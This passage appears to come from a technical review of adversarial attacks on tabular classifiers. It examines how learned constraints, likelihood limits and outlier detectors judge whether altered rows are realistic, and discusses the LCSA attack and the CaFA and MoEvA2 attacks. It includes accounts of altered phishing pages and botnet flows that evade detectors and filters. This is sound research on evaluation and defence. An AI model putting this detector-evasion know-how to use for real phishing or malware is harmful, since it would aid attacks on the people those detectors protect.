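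Covariance describes only average, linear relationships between numeric variables. For the credit data, the researchers treated discrete features as continuous and dropped categorical features with no natural order.

### Density thresholds and outlier detectors

A density threshold applies to the altered row rather than to the change. If the analyst sets the threshold so that 95% of real rows pass, the other 5% fail even when unaltered.

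In a table with many columns, the row with the highest density can be unlike real rows. With 100 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, density is highest where every feature equals its mean, but real rows have a squared distance of about 100 from that point because each feature adds 1 on average. Some detectors therefore test for typicality, accepting only rows whose log density is close to the average for real rows.

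An isolation forest scores outliers without estimating density. It builds many trees that repeatedly split the data at a random value of a random column. A row in a sparse region ends up alone after few splits, so it gets a high outlier score. The analyst chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Because each split uses a single column, the forest may easily miss a loan file whose total is one dollar more than the sum of its parts.

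### Why density depends on the units

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density rankings depend on how the analyst expresses the features. Switching from dollars to cents divides every density by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged, but taking logarithms can reverse it. If z = ln x, the density of z is x times the density of x. The following made-up example compares two payments:

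| Payment | Density per dollar | Density per unit of ln(dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| $1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

A density threshold of 0.001 per dollar accepts the $10 payment and rejects the $1,000 one, while a threshold of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale does the opposite. Both densities are correct, so a better density model would not show which payment is unusual.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-expressing continuous features in a suitable way can produce almost any ranking of rows by density. With two or more features, it can even swap the densities of an ordinary row and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness. Categories have probabilities instead of densities, but these also depend on how the analyst defines the categories. For example, dividing one common service into 50 narrower ones makes each look rare.

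One remedy is to divide the density by that of a background distribution, since re-expressing the features multiplies both densities by the same factor. The analyst must then choose the background, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

### The Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack

Zhou and colleagues combine a likelihood limit with a learned causal graph in their Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack (LCSA). The attack uses structural causal models. Each is a directed graph without cycles, plus one equation per feature:

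xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of xⱼ, noise).

The parents of a feature are the features with arrows into it. LCSA trains 10 such models, each on a different random sample of the rows, with a small neural network for each equation. It learns the arrows and fits the networks at the same time, minimising the prediction error with penalties for extra arrows and for cycles.

Each model then keeps the strongest 10% of its possible links. For a phishing table with 63 features, this gives about 390 links, regardless of how many real dependencies the table contains.

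The attack makes a direct change νⱼ to each feature and adds a "ripple" from the feature's parents:

δⱼ = νⱼ + average over models of [ fⱼ(altered parents) − fⱼ(original parents) ].

It works through the features in the order of the graph, so each change passes from causes to effects. ConAML, an earlier attack covered in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, did something similar for industrial control systems but adjusted the dependent variables linearly.

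LCSA scores a row by how poorly its features match the learned equations:

S(x) = average over models of [ Σ (xⱼ − fⱼ)² / 2σⱼ² + Σ −ln p(xⱼ | parents) ].

The first sum covers numerical features, where σⱼ is the typical prediction error, and the second covers categories. Apart from a constant, S is the negative log-likelihood, so a higher score means a less likely row. The attack accepts an altered row only if

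S(x + δ) − S(x) ≤ γ.

The search runs for 20 steps. The first four only increase the classifier's loss, and the rest add a penalty that grows while the row exceeds the limit. A categorical feature can be a mixture of categories during the search, and the attack picks the most probable one at the end. It keeps a row only if it fools the classifier and meets the limit.

### One step on a chain

Suppose x₂ = 2x₁ plus noise with a variance of 0.01, and a row has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.03. The attack raises x₁ by 0.1. The learned equation then raises x₂ by 2(1.1) − 2(1.0) = 0.2, to 2.23.

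| Change | x₁ | x₂ | x₂ − 2x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.03 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| x₁ alone | 1.1 | 2.03 | −0.17 | 1.445 |
| x₁ with ripple | 1.1 | 2.23 | 0.03 | 0.045 |

The ripple preserves the row's own noise of 0.03, so the score for x₂ does not change. Moving x₁ alone adds 1.4.

The ripple does not make any row unreachable, because the attack can cancel it. For example, setting ν₂ = −0.2 gives the second row of the table. Only the likelihood limit excludes rows. A later step can also undo part of the ripple. If no feature may change by more than 0.15, the attack cuts the rise in x₂ from 0.2 to 0.15, which breaks the relation slightly.

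The ripple mainly improves the search. If the classifier responds to x₂ but not to x₁, the gradient for x₁ is zero, so PGD leaves x₁ unchanged. In LCSA, changing x₁ also changes x₂, so x₁ receives a useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues tested a version without the ripple on detectors of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The detectors' average accuracy was 93.1% under this version and 58.0% under the full attack.

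### How strict the likelihood limit is

Zhou and colleagues set γ to a quantile of the training rows' scores, using the median in their main experiments. This is more lenient than capping a row's total score at the median, because γ limits only the increase. A row that starts at the median may therefore end with twice the median score.

For a table with 63 numerical features, Gaussian noise and accurate equations, the scores of real rows would have a median of about 31 and a standard deviation of about 5.6. LCSA could then raise a median row's score to 62, which almost no real row would reach. Lowering γ to the 10th percentile would hardly help, since it is still about 25.

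The results on the phishing data fit this calculation. Tightening γ from the median to the 10th percentile raised the detectors' average accuracy under attack only from 10.0% to 14.5%, while reducing the distance limit from 0.5 to 0.1 raised it to 48.2%. These figures come from the paper's chart, which matches its appendix. The main text gives lower accuracies for some of the tighter limits.

### Likely rows and possible rows

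A likelihood limit, like a decoder's training loss, barely penalises a small violation of an exact rule. Suppose a learned equation predicts a loan's total from its parts with a typical error of $5. If the original total matched the prediction, changing it by $1 adds only 1²/(2 × 5²) = 0.02 to the score. Any reasonable limit would accept the altered file, even though it is impossible.

A likelihood limit can also reject rare but genuine events. If DNS runs over TCP in one flow out of 10,000, and the model estimates this correctly, changing a DNS flow from UDP to TCP adds about ln 10,000 = 9.2. With γ = 5, the attack would accept the impossible loan file and reject the genuine flow. No single value of γ can fix both errors, because the model assigns the impossible row a higher likelihood than the genuine flow.

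A more accurate equation would help with the loan file. If the typical error fell to 10 cents, the same $1 discrepancy would add 50. But a neural network only approximates an exact sum, and the distance limit and the final choice of categories can introduce further errors.

### Robust accuracy on five datasets

Zhou and colleagues attacked five neural networks for tabular data on each of five datasets: phishing pages (URL), loans (LCLD), botnet traffic (CTU), intensive-care patients (WiDS) and Windows malware. The table shows the average robust accuracy of the five networks, in per cent, with an L2 (straight-line) distance limit of 0.5 and γ set at the median. The VAE attack is He and colleagues' latent search.

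| Dataset | No attack | VAE attack | CaFA | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.4 | 47.0 | 39.7 | 34.8 | 69.5 | 10.0 |
| LCLD | 67.7 | 30.9 | 25.5 | 19.4 | 43.0 | 11.8 |
| CTU | 95.9 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| WiDS | 76.5 | 61.1 | 54.7 | 47.6 | 62.0 | 40.2 |
| Malware | 95.1 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 91.9 | 93.5 | 88.9 |

The study also tested a limit of 0.5 on the change in any single feature. It reports that LCSA did best in 45 of 50 cases across both limits. Four of those 45 were ties on the botnet data, where no attack changed anything, so LCSA won outright in 41.

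LCSA evidently misses many adversarial rows. Every change with an L2 length of at most 0.5 also changes each feature by at most 0.5, so the per-feature limit gives an attacker strictly more freedom than the L2 limit. Yet in 21 of the 25 comparisons, the network was more accurate against LCSA under the per-feature limit.

The distance limit may also have affected the attacks unequally. Switching one category changes a 1 to 0 and a 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1.41, so a limit of 0.5 on the whole row would forbid every such switch. As the paper describes it, LCSA's update applies the limit only to numerical features. If the other attacks applied it to categories too, they had fewer options.

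### Scoring rivals by LCSA's own limit

The comparison required every attack to satisfy both the learned limit γ and the distance limit, and counted any row that violated either as correctly classified. LCSA searches for rows that satisfy γ, while the other attacks were designed for different constraints, such as CaFA's mined rules.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested CAPGD and MoEvA2 on four of the same datasets, using hand-written rules instead of the learned limit. Without an attack, its networks had the same accuracies as those in the LCSA study. MoEvA2 lowered accuracy much more in this study, to an average of 34.8% on the phishing data, compared with 69.5% in the LCSA study, and to 0.0% for one network, TabNet, on the botnet data, compared with 26.1%. The learned limit may have rejected many of the rows MoEvA2 produced, although differences in settings could also contribute. CAPGD's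 results were nearly the same in both studies.

The LCSA comparison also leaves out the strongest method from that paper, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and then uses MoEvA2 on the rows where CAPGD fails. Zhou and colleagues excluded CAA because they had already tested CAPGD and MoEvA2. But each attack succeeds on some rows where the other fails, so the combination is stronger than either alone.

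### Testing the rows against hand-written rules

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues checked altered rows against the hand-written rules for these datasets. LCSA broke at least one rule in 4.1% of rows on the phishing data, 7.5% on malware, 13.1% on patients, 22.6% on loans and 51.5% on botnet traffic. These were the lowest rates of any attack in the study. CaFA's rates ranged from 22.1% to 63.2%, but the test used outputs before any repair, which put CaFA at a disadvantage because repair is part of its method.

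The robust accuracies are calculated without these rules, so an LCSA row could break one and still count as a success. The next table estimates the possible effect. The worst case assumes that every rule-breaking row counted as a success and that both measurements cover the same rows. All figures are percentages averaged over the five networks.

| Dataset | LCSA accuracy, learned limit | LCSA rows breaking a rule | LCSA accuracy, worst case under the rules | CAA accuracy under the rules |
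|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 10.0 | 4.1 | 14.1 | 27.6 |
| LCLD | 11.8 | 22.6 | 34.4 | 12.9 |
| CTU | 60.1 | 51.5 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| WiDS | 40.2 | 13.1 | 53.3 | 45.2 |

On the phishing data, LCSA does better than CAA even in the worst case, although it also had to meet the learned limit. On the other three datasets, it could be slightly better than CAA or considerably worse. In the worst case for the botnet data, every successful LCSA row would be impossible. The study does not report how many rows both fool the network and satisfy the hand-written rules, which would settle the comparison.

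### Four structures with known equations

Real datasets do not come with their true causal equations, so Zhou and colleagues also generated four datasets of 10,000 rows, each with four numerical features and a different causal structure. In the chain, each feature affects the next. In the collider, two features jointly cause a third, and in the confounder, one feature causes two others. The cyclic structure contains a feedback loop, which LCSA's graphs cannot represent.

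The structural error is the average gap between each altered feature and the value that the true equation computes from its altered parents. The table shows robust accuracy as a percentage, followed by this error.

| Structure | CaFA | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 18.7 / 0.80 | 8.3 / 1.59 | 13.9 / 0.14 |
| Collider | 31.8 / 1.05 | 19.5 / 2.28 | 16.2 / 0.11 |
| Confounder | 25.3 / 0.95 | 14.8 / 2.01 | 16.7 / 0.08 |
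| Cyclic | 29.8 / 1.47 | 18.7 / 2.15 | 15.3 / 0.64 |

CAPGD fooled the classifier more often on the chain and the confounder, but its rows were much further from the true equations. LCSA had the lowest error of the methods compared on all four structures. Its own error was highest on the cyclic structure, as expected given its missing feedback loop. These results are the best evidence that LCSA can learn real relations, since the equations are independent of its own limit.

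The researchers then damaged the learned graphs for the three structures without a loop. With 40% of the confounder's links deleted, robust accuracy was still only 29.5%. The chain was more sensitive, because a single missing link stops a change from reaching everything downstream, but the attack remained strong with up to 20% of the chain's links deleted. When they reversed links in the confounder, robust accuracy stayed below 35% while the structural error rose to 9.2.

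The error of 9.2 is more than 100 times the original 0.08 and more than four times CAPGD's. Zhou and colleagues interpret these results as a safety margin because the attack still works with an imperfect graph. However, the same damaged model is used both to alter the rows and to check whether they are acceptable, so the success rate can be high even when the graph is wrong.

### Why data need not reveal causal direction

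Two causal models with opposite directions can produce the same data distribution. Suppose A causes B, with B = A + noise, where A and the noise are independent Gaussians with variance 1. B then has variance 2. A model in which B causes A, with A = 0.5B + noise and a noise variance of 0.5, gives the same joint distribution. No number of recorded rows can distinguish the two models, but an experiment that changed A and observed B could.

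*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) explains that ordinary data often narrow the causal graph only to a set of equivalent graphs. Extra assumptions can make the directions of the edges identifiable, such as linear equations with non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. Linear Gaussian models are also identifiable if all the noise variances are equal, but changing the units of one feature makes them unequal.

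LCSA learns links between numerical features by minimising squared error, so the direction of a link can depend on the features' units. A feature without parents adds its whole variance to the error, while a feature with a parent adds only the variance that the parent doesn't explain. In the example, the total error is 1 + 1 = 2 if A causes B and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 if B causes A, so LCSA correctly chooses A as the cause. If the analyst multiplies A by 10, the totals become 100 + 1 = 101 and 2 + 50 = 52, and LCSA chooses B.

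Reisach and colleagues found that common simulations hide this problem because variance in the simulated data tends to grow from causes to effects. Two well-known algorithms that also search for links and equations together did very well on such data. After the researchers gave every feature the same variance, the algorithms recovered neither the true graph nor the set of graphs equivalent to it.

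LCSA's synthetic data partly follow the same pattern. In the confounder case, for instance, the published equations make variance rise along every link. If the models learned from the raw values, these tests may make finding the right direction of a link look easier than it is in real tables.

Getting the causal direction wrong does not necessarily make the likelihood limit wrong. In the Gaussian example, both models assign the same likelihood to every row, so the limit would allow the same changes under either. However, the direction does affect what happens to B when A is raised by 1. B also rises by 1 if A causes B, but stays the same if B causes A.

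Causal direction matters more if an analyst wants to predict the side effects of a real action. A higher income can move someone into a higher tax bracket, but correcting the bracket on a form does not raise their income.

### Adversarial training and transfer to tree models

Zhou and colleagues also used LCSA for adversarial training. On the phishing data, this raised the accuracy of one network, TabTransformer, under LCSA from 2.1% to 88.9%, and lowered its accuracy without an attack from 93.6% to 91.5%. The trained network also resisted other attacks, though less well, with 85.4% accuracy under CaFA and 84.2% under MoEvA2. LCSA was the strongest of the three attacks before training and the weakest afterwards, so testing a network trained this way with LCSA alone would overstate its robustness. These tests again used the learned limit, so they do not cover possible rows outside it.

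The altered rows also fooled models that LCSA cannot attack directly. Phishing rows altered to fool TabNet reduced the accuracy of two tree models, XGBoost from 97.4% to 32.4% and LightGBM from 98.2% to 35.1%. MoEvA2, the next most effective attack, reduced their accuracy to 37.1% and 49.6%.

### Detection by an isolation forest

To test realism further, Zhou and colleagues trained an isolation forest on each dataset and measured how many successful adversarial rows it flagged.

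| Dataset | PGD | VAE attack | CaFA | MoEvA2 | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 70.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 38.3% | 19.4% |
| LCLD | 58.1% | 59.4% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 10.3% |
| CTU | 98.3% | 79.8% | 73.7% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| WiDS | 90.4% | 92.7% | 63.2% | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Malware | 75.4% | 55.3% | 39.7% | 48.3% | 23.2% |

The forest flagged the VAE attack more often than CaFA on all five datasets, although the VAE attack was designed to stay close to real data. He and colleagues reported much lower outlier rates for the VAE attack, between 0% and 36.1% across their six datasets. On phishing data from the same source, they reported rates of 8.1% to 17.8%, compared with 48.1% here.

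The two studies used very different detectors. He and colleagues tested the latent code in the same latent space the attack used, with a threshold that may have been too lenient. Zhou and colleagues' isolation forest examines the decoded row, so it can also detect the decoder's mistakes. He and colleagues also counted all attacked rows, while Zhou and colleagues counted only rows where the attack succeeded, which may have moved further from the originals.

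He et al. penalised large changes to the latent code but set no fixed limit, whereas Zhou et al. imposed both a distance limit and the learned limit. Tighter limits should make altered rows harder to detect, so this difference in budgets probably does not explain the higher detection rate.

The study does not report the forest's false alarm rate on unaltered rows, which makes the forest's results hard to interpret. Phishing pages and botnet flows may look unusual before anyone changes them, especially if "benign" training data means only legitimate pages and traffic. If the forest flags half of the unaltered botnet flows, LCSA's 52.9% would be close to the best possible result, but if it flags 5%, most of LCSA's successful botnet rows would be recognisably abnormal.

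Some of the percentages also seem to be based on very few rows. PGD and CaFA hardly reduced the botnet detectors' accuracy, so there were almost no successful attacks to run through the forest, unless the study defined success differently for this test.

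## When learned constraints are too loose or too strict

Every method for learning constraints has to extrapolate, because it starts from rows that occurred and ordinary tables do not list the rows that cannot occur. If the method extends the limits too far beyond the data, the constraint set accepts impossible rows, and if it doesn't extend them far enough, the set rejects genuine ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors for several constraint sets and found that the same model could appear much more or less vulnerable depending on the set used.

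### Learning from possible rows alone

A traffic log with no DNS over TCP could come from a network that blocks this combination or from one that allows it but rarely carries it. A method that uses only the log must give the same answer about whether the combination is allowed on both networks, so it is wrong about one of them.

In a 1967 study of how a learner could identify a language from example sentences, E. Mark Gold proved that even endless data may not solve this problem. His argument also applies to a column of counts whose maximum is unknown and may not exist. A learner who always guesses the largest value so far will eventually be right if there is a maximum, but never if there isn't. A learner who decides there is no maximum may be wrong, and no later row will contradict that guess. If the learner goes back to a finite maximum whenever no larger value turns up, rows arriving in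 a certain order can keep the guesses changing forever, so no strategy succeeds in every case. Labelled impossible values make the task easy, because the learner can assume there is no maximum until an impossible value appears.

In 1987, Natarajan studied learners that must never accept an impossible case, and *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work. A learner can avoid such errors by accepting only the rows allowed by every candidate rule set that fits the data. Valiant's algorithm does this for clauses, and its guarantee carries over. If the true limits are among the candidates, the learner may reject possible rows but will never accept impossible ones.

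This rule can produce a region that is not one of the candidates. Suppose an analyst knows that a network carries all the common services plus exactly one of 100 legacy services, and the log shows only the common ones. Every candidate includes a legacy service, so none consists of the common services alone. A learner that must return a candidate has to include a legacy service without evidence for it. If it chooses at random, any particular impossible service has only a 1% chance of being accepted.

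Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner can stay within a family of rule sets if and only if the family is not too flexible and the risk can always be spread over a limited number of candidates, as in the example. This result disproves Natarajan's conjecture that the condition for his stricter setting would also apply here. Ranges avoid the problem because any overlap of ranges is another range, and clauses of bounded width avoid it too. Ellipsoids fitted around the data do not, because the overlap of two ellipsoids is rarely an ellipsoid.

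Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, describe a family for which the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) cannot settle whether a learner that makes no random choices exists. Their example needs an uncountably infinite set of possible rows, so it does not affect stored tables.

An expert who knows whether DNS over TCP is possible could settle the original question. In Valiant's model, the learner could ask such questions, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that this makes more families learnable than seeing only possible rows does.

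### How often a sample misses a rare pattern

If a valid pattern makes up one row in 10,000, the chance that n independent rows do not include it is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Rows in the sample | Chance that the pattern is absent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 39,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

In the experiment by Silva and colleagues, A2PM learned its limits from 1,000 flows, and CaFA's training set for the bank data has about 39,000 rows. Limits learned from real logs may be worse than the table indicates, because flows recorded in the same hour tend to be similar and so are not independent.

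Suppose a domain has 100 rare patterns, each with a frequency of one in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 rows will miss about 37 of them on average. A rule set that accepts only observed patterns will then reject 37% of the rare patterns but only about 0.37% of new rows, so its completeness on ordinary traffic would look excellent, at 99.6%. But an attacker can choose rare patterns deliberately, so their low frequency in ordinary traffic gives little protection.

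### Noise, bins, rule languages and drift

A recording error and a rare genuine event both appear in the data as a few rows that break an otherwise reliable rule. Mining that allows no exceptions drops the rule, which leaves the constraints too loose if the rows were errors, while mining that tolerates a few exceptions keeps it, which leaves them too strict if the rows were genuine. FastADC's threshold is high enough that the rule will usually be kept. In the bank training set, a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 clients would fit about four of them, and it would take nearly 200 to exceed the threshold.

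Binning makes the rules looser by hiding relations within a bin. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest these relations may be vital when an attack makes only small changes. Their Valiant-type rules for the bank data use four bins per measurement, which gives three edges. Their attack normally moves a measurement by at most 1/30 of its range. If the values are spread evenly, a move of that size crosses an edge about 3/30 of the time, or 10%. The other 90% of moves stay within a bin, so the rules can't detect them.

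A limited rule language can make learned constraints too loose or too strict. In the earlier examples, denial constraints were too loose for link percentages and too strict for client 4. Dyrmishi and colleagues note in their review that incomplete or poorly specified constraints can let through invalid adversarial examples or leave too little room for valid ones.

Even a constraint set that was accurate when mined can become wrong as the domain changes. Its rules may reject traffic from a service the network has since added, and they still accept flows that can no longer occur because a service was withdrawn.

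### The trade-off for fitted regions

A fitted region has no individual rules to keep or discard, but its size involves the same choice. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, analyse the smallest region that contains at least a chosen share α of real rows:

G* = the region G with the smallest volume μ(G), subject to P(G) ≥ α.

P(G) is the probability that a real row falls in G, which is the region's completeness weighted by how often rows occur. The volume μ(G) is the amount of feature space G covers. It roughly measures looseness, because a larger region has more room for impossible rows.

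The table shows how quickly the volume grows if the columns are independent Gaussians with the same variance. Volumes are multiples of the 90% region's volume.

| Share of real rows enclosed | Volume, one column | Volume, 10 columns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 99.9% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

With 10 Gaussian columns, cutting the rejected share of genuine rows from 10% to 1% makes the accepted region more than six times as large. This calculation doesn't measure how much of the added space is impossible. In this example none of it is, because a Gaussian variable can take any value, but in a table with exact rules most of it could be.

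If the rows have a density, the smallest region for a given α is defined by a density threshold like those described earlier. It consists of the rows above the threshold, plus possibly some exactly at it. Scott and Nowak argue that α is easier to choose than the threshold itself. An analyst can decide to accept 95% of real rows without knowing their density or adjusting for units. As with density rankings, though, taking logarithms can change which rows the region contains.

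In practice, P is unknown and the analyst has only a sample. Scott and Nowak's basic method chooses the smallest candidate region that contains at least α − φ of the sample, where φ is a tolerance for sampling error. For a fixed list of N candidate regions and n rows,

φ = √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region is no larger than the best candidate and contains at least α − 2φ of real rows. For a million candidates, 10,000 rows and δ = 0.05, φ is about 3 percentage points. With a target α of 95%, the guarantee is therefore at least 89% of real rows.

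The analyst can choose which error to risk by replacing φ with νφ, where ν is between −1 and 1. At ν = 1, the region may reject too many real rows but is unlikely to be larger than necessary. At ν = −1, the region must contain α + φ of the sample, so it very probably accepts at least α of real rows but may be too large.

An attack evaluation ideally needs the region for α = 1, which contains every possible row. A sample cannot determine this region without further assumptions, because the smallest region that contains all the sampled rows is just those rows. Restricting the candidate regions to simple shapes keeps the estimate from shrinking to the sampled rows, but the true region may not have a simple shape. Scott and Nowak show that the estimate approaches the ideal region for any α below 1 if the family of candidate regions becomes more flexible at a suitable rate as the sample grows.

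### How Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the rules

Nobody can list every possible row, so Ben-Tov and colleagues estimated soundness and completeness on 1,500 bank clients held out from mining. The estimate of completeness is simply the share of these clients who satisfy the whole rule set T.

Measuring soundness requires impossible rows, which the researchers made by breaking golden constraints. For each client who satisfied T, they took each golden constraint in turn and gave the client a random value that broke it. For example, a client whom the bank had never contacted before might get "success" as the previous outcome. T should reject these altered rows, and the soundness score is the share that it rejects.

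The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × completeness × soundness / (completeness + soundness).

It is low if either measure is low. The next table gives the results for the bank data. The number of tests is the number of conditions a row must satisfy.

| Rule set | Tests | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant-type clauses | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| 100 denial constraints, one reference row each | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
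| 5,000 denial constraints, one reference row each | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 reference rows each | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

The Valiant-type clauses, which use the most permissive setting of k, are far too loose by this test. They accept more than 90% of the altered clients, and 100 denial constraints do almost as well as all 51,000 clauses.

Together, the 3.5 million tests are far too strict, although each one rejects very few clients. If the tests failed independently, each would need to reject only about one client in 1.8 million to produce a completeness of 14.4%. Under the same assumption, each of the 5,000 tests would reject one client in 40,000. These figures are only rough guides because the tests overlap, but a set of rules can have a high error rate even when each rule has a low one.

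### What the soundness score leaves out

The soundness score depends on these four golden constraints, which two of the researchers, Deutch and Frost, had derived in an earlier study:

| Golden constraint | Clients who satisfy it |
|---|---|
| If the bank never contacted the client before, the previous outcome is "unknown" | 100% |
| The bank never contacted the client before if and only if the previous outcome is "unknown" | 100% |
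| Students are single and at most 35 years old | 99.8% |
| Administrators have a secondary education | 100% |

The first constraint is half of the second, so half of the soundness score comes from the same two columns. A rule set could reach 75% by catching every violation of three constraints and missing the fourth completely. The study reports only the overall score, so it does not show whether the 5,000 constraints have such a gap.

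The constraints about students and administrators describe the bank's usual clients, not every possible client. A 40-year-old can be a student, and an administrator can have a degree. In the data, 0.2% of clients break the student rule. The test counts a rule set as sound because it rejects such people, even though rejecting them makes it too strict.

Random violations may also be easier to catch than an attacker's changes. If ages run from 20 to 90 and students can be at most 35, a random age above the limit is often far above it. But an attack that can change a value by only 1/30 of its range can add only about two years, and a rule that rejects a 70-year-old student may accept one aged 37. An attack also searches for rows that the model misclassifies and the rules accept, so even a small gap in the rules can account for a large share of its successes.

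The F1 score is unusual because its soundness term, which Ben-Tov and colleagues compare to precision, measures the share of impossible rows that T rejects. Precision would be the share of accepted rows that are possible. If each genuine client that T accepts has one altered copy, the 5,000 denial constraints accept about 25 altered copies for every 100 genuine clients, so their estimated precision is 80%. For the Valiant-type clauses it is 52%, barely better than the 50% without any rules.

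With these values as the precision, F1 is 84% for the 5,000 denial constraints, 68% for the Valiant-type clauses and 25% for the 3.5 million tests. The 5,000 constraints still rank first, but the other two swap ranks. The exact values assume one impossible row for each genuine one, but the real ratio is unknown.

The researchers also chose the 5,000 constraints because they had the highest F1 score on these same clients and golden constraints, so the score might be slightly lower on new data.

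### How the rules change the attack's success rate

Ben-Tov and colleagues then ran CaFA on the bank data with different numbers of denial constraints. With the loosest set, whose F1 score was 13%, CaFA's feasible success rate was about 78%. With a set that scored 80%, the rate was about 30%. In the main experiments, CaFA's changes made about 78% of the model's predictions wrong before any repair, so the loosest set apparently blocked almost no successful attacks.

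The difference between rule types is even larger. With the same model and attack method, CaFA succeeds 87.8% of the time under the Valiant-type clauses and 27.3% of the time under the 5,000 denial constraints. These rates correspond to robust accuracies of 12% and 73%.

The higher success rate almost certainly overstates the model's vulnerability, because the clauses accept most of the impossible clients in the soundness test. But the lower rate could understate it, because the 5,000 constraints reject 11.7% of unaltered clients. Altered clients who could exist may be more likely than unaltered ones to have an unusual combination of values and be rejected. The experiment does not show how many of the rejected adversarial rows were impossible rather than just rare.

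Additional rules can stop attacks whether or not they are true, so a low attack success rate is not evidence that the rules are accurate. Ben-Tov and colleagues present the fall in success rate from 78% to 30% as evidence that high-quality constraints make attacks harder, but the better sets in this comparison also contained more rules. The 3.5 million tests have an F1 score of only 25%, yet they would probably stop even more attacks, since 86% of clients fail them before the attack begins.

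On the phishing data, F1 also rose and the success rate fell as the number of constraints grew. No golden constraints existed for this dataset, so the researchers wrote five. One requires a web address to contain more characters than digits, and three concern the percentages of different kinds of link. Again, one rule does not quite hold, since 0.1% of the pages have link percentages that add up to more than 100%.

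### Eleven real phishing pages

A better test is whether someone can build the object that an altered row describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this with 11 phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive. They computed each page's features as a row, ran several attacks on the rows, and tried to build a working page by hand to match each altered row. They recorded whether the page was possible and whether it evaded their detector.

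The best attacks produced working pages that evaded the detector in six of the 11 cases. Ordinary PGD did worse, with and without Valiant-type rules. TabPGD made some attacks practical just by respecting the structure constraints, such as whole-number lengths. Changing fewer features helped further. The pages the researchers managed to build kept their original appearance.

CaFA did no better with the mined denial constraints than with TabPGD and CWL0 alone, which limit the number of changed features and use no mined rules. The mined rules had missed the subtler relations between link percentages, so rows repaired to satisfy them could still describe impossible pages.

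On the phishing table, by contrast, repair raised the same attack's feasible success rate by 11 percentage points. But that rate measures compliance with the mined rules, the same rules the repair enforces, so the increase is not evidence that the rules describe real pages.

The study used only 11 pages, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit. Each page changes the success rate by nine percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for six successes out of 11 is 23% to 83%. The researchers also judged for themselves which pages were possible. The pages were recent in 2024, but the rules came from a dataset published in 2019, so some rules may have been out of date.

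### False rejections and their cost

A defender can flag rows for review when they break learned constraints. The review workload depends mainly on how many genuine rows the constraints reject. Sheatsley and colleagues counted these rejections by learning constraints from training rows and checking them on test rows. The constraints rejected 401 network flows, or 1.7%, and 14 phishing pages, or 0.45%. The researchers concluded that the constraints generalise well.

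The following table adds the rates implied by the completeness figures of Ben-Tov and colleagues and applies each rate to 100,000 genuine rows.

| Rules | Data | Genuine rows rejected | Rejections per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses, Sheatsley and colleagues | Phishing | 0.45% | 450 |
| Clauses, Sheatsley and colleagues | NSL-KDD (network) | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| Clauses, Ben-Tov and colleagues | Bank | 0.9% | 900 |
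| 5,000 denial constraints | Phishing | 4.6% | 4,600 |
| 5,000 denial constraints | Bank | 11.7% | 11,700 |
| 5,000 denial constraints | Adult (census) | 15.3% | 15,300 |

If each review takes one minute, reviewing 450 rejections takes 7.5 hours and reviewing 11,700 takes 195 hours. Part of this difference comes from the data. But even on the phishing data alone, the denial constraints rejected about 10 times as many genuine pages as the clauses did, although the two studies split the data differently.

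The clauses' low rejection rates are limited evidence of their quality, because an empty rule set would reject nothing. Suppose 100 impossible rows of the kind used in the soundness test were mixed with rows from 100,000 genuine bank clients. The clauses would catch about eight of the impossible rows and reject 900 genuine clients, while the denial constraints would catch about 75 and reject 11,700. In either case, fewer than 1% of the rejected rows would be impossible.

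A filter is also less useful against an attacker who knows its rules. On the bank data, 84% of the rows altered by TabPGD with CWL0 broke the 5,000 denial constraints. After CaFA repaired the rows to satisfy those constraints, only 34% broke them. Under the Valiant-type clauses, every repaired row complied, so a filter based on them would have caught none.

Sheatsley and colleagues also suggest using the rejection rate to detect drift. If the rate rises above a set threshold, the traffic may have changed and the rules may need updating. But a threshold on the total rate cannot identify the cause. Suppose the usual rate is 1.7% and a new, legitimate service that breaks an old rule grows to 2% of all flows. The rate then rises to about 3.7%, which would trigger an alarm set at 3%. If 1% of flows are instead adversarial and 60% of those break a rule, as with ordinary PGD, the rate rises only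 to about 2.3%, which would not trigger the alarm.

An analyst would have to inspect the rejected flows to learn why the rate had risen. If the flows are genuine, one pass of Valiant's algorithm over them deletes every clause they contradict.
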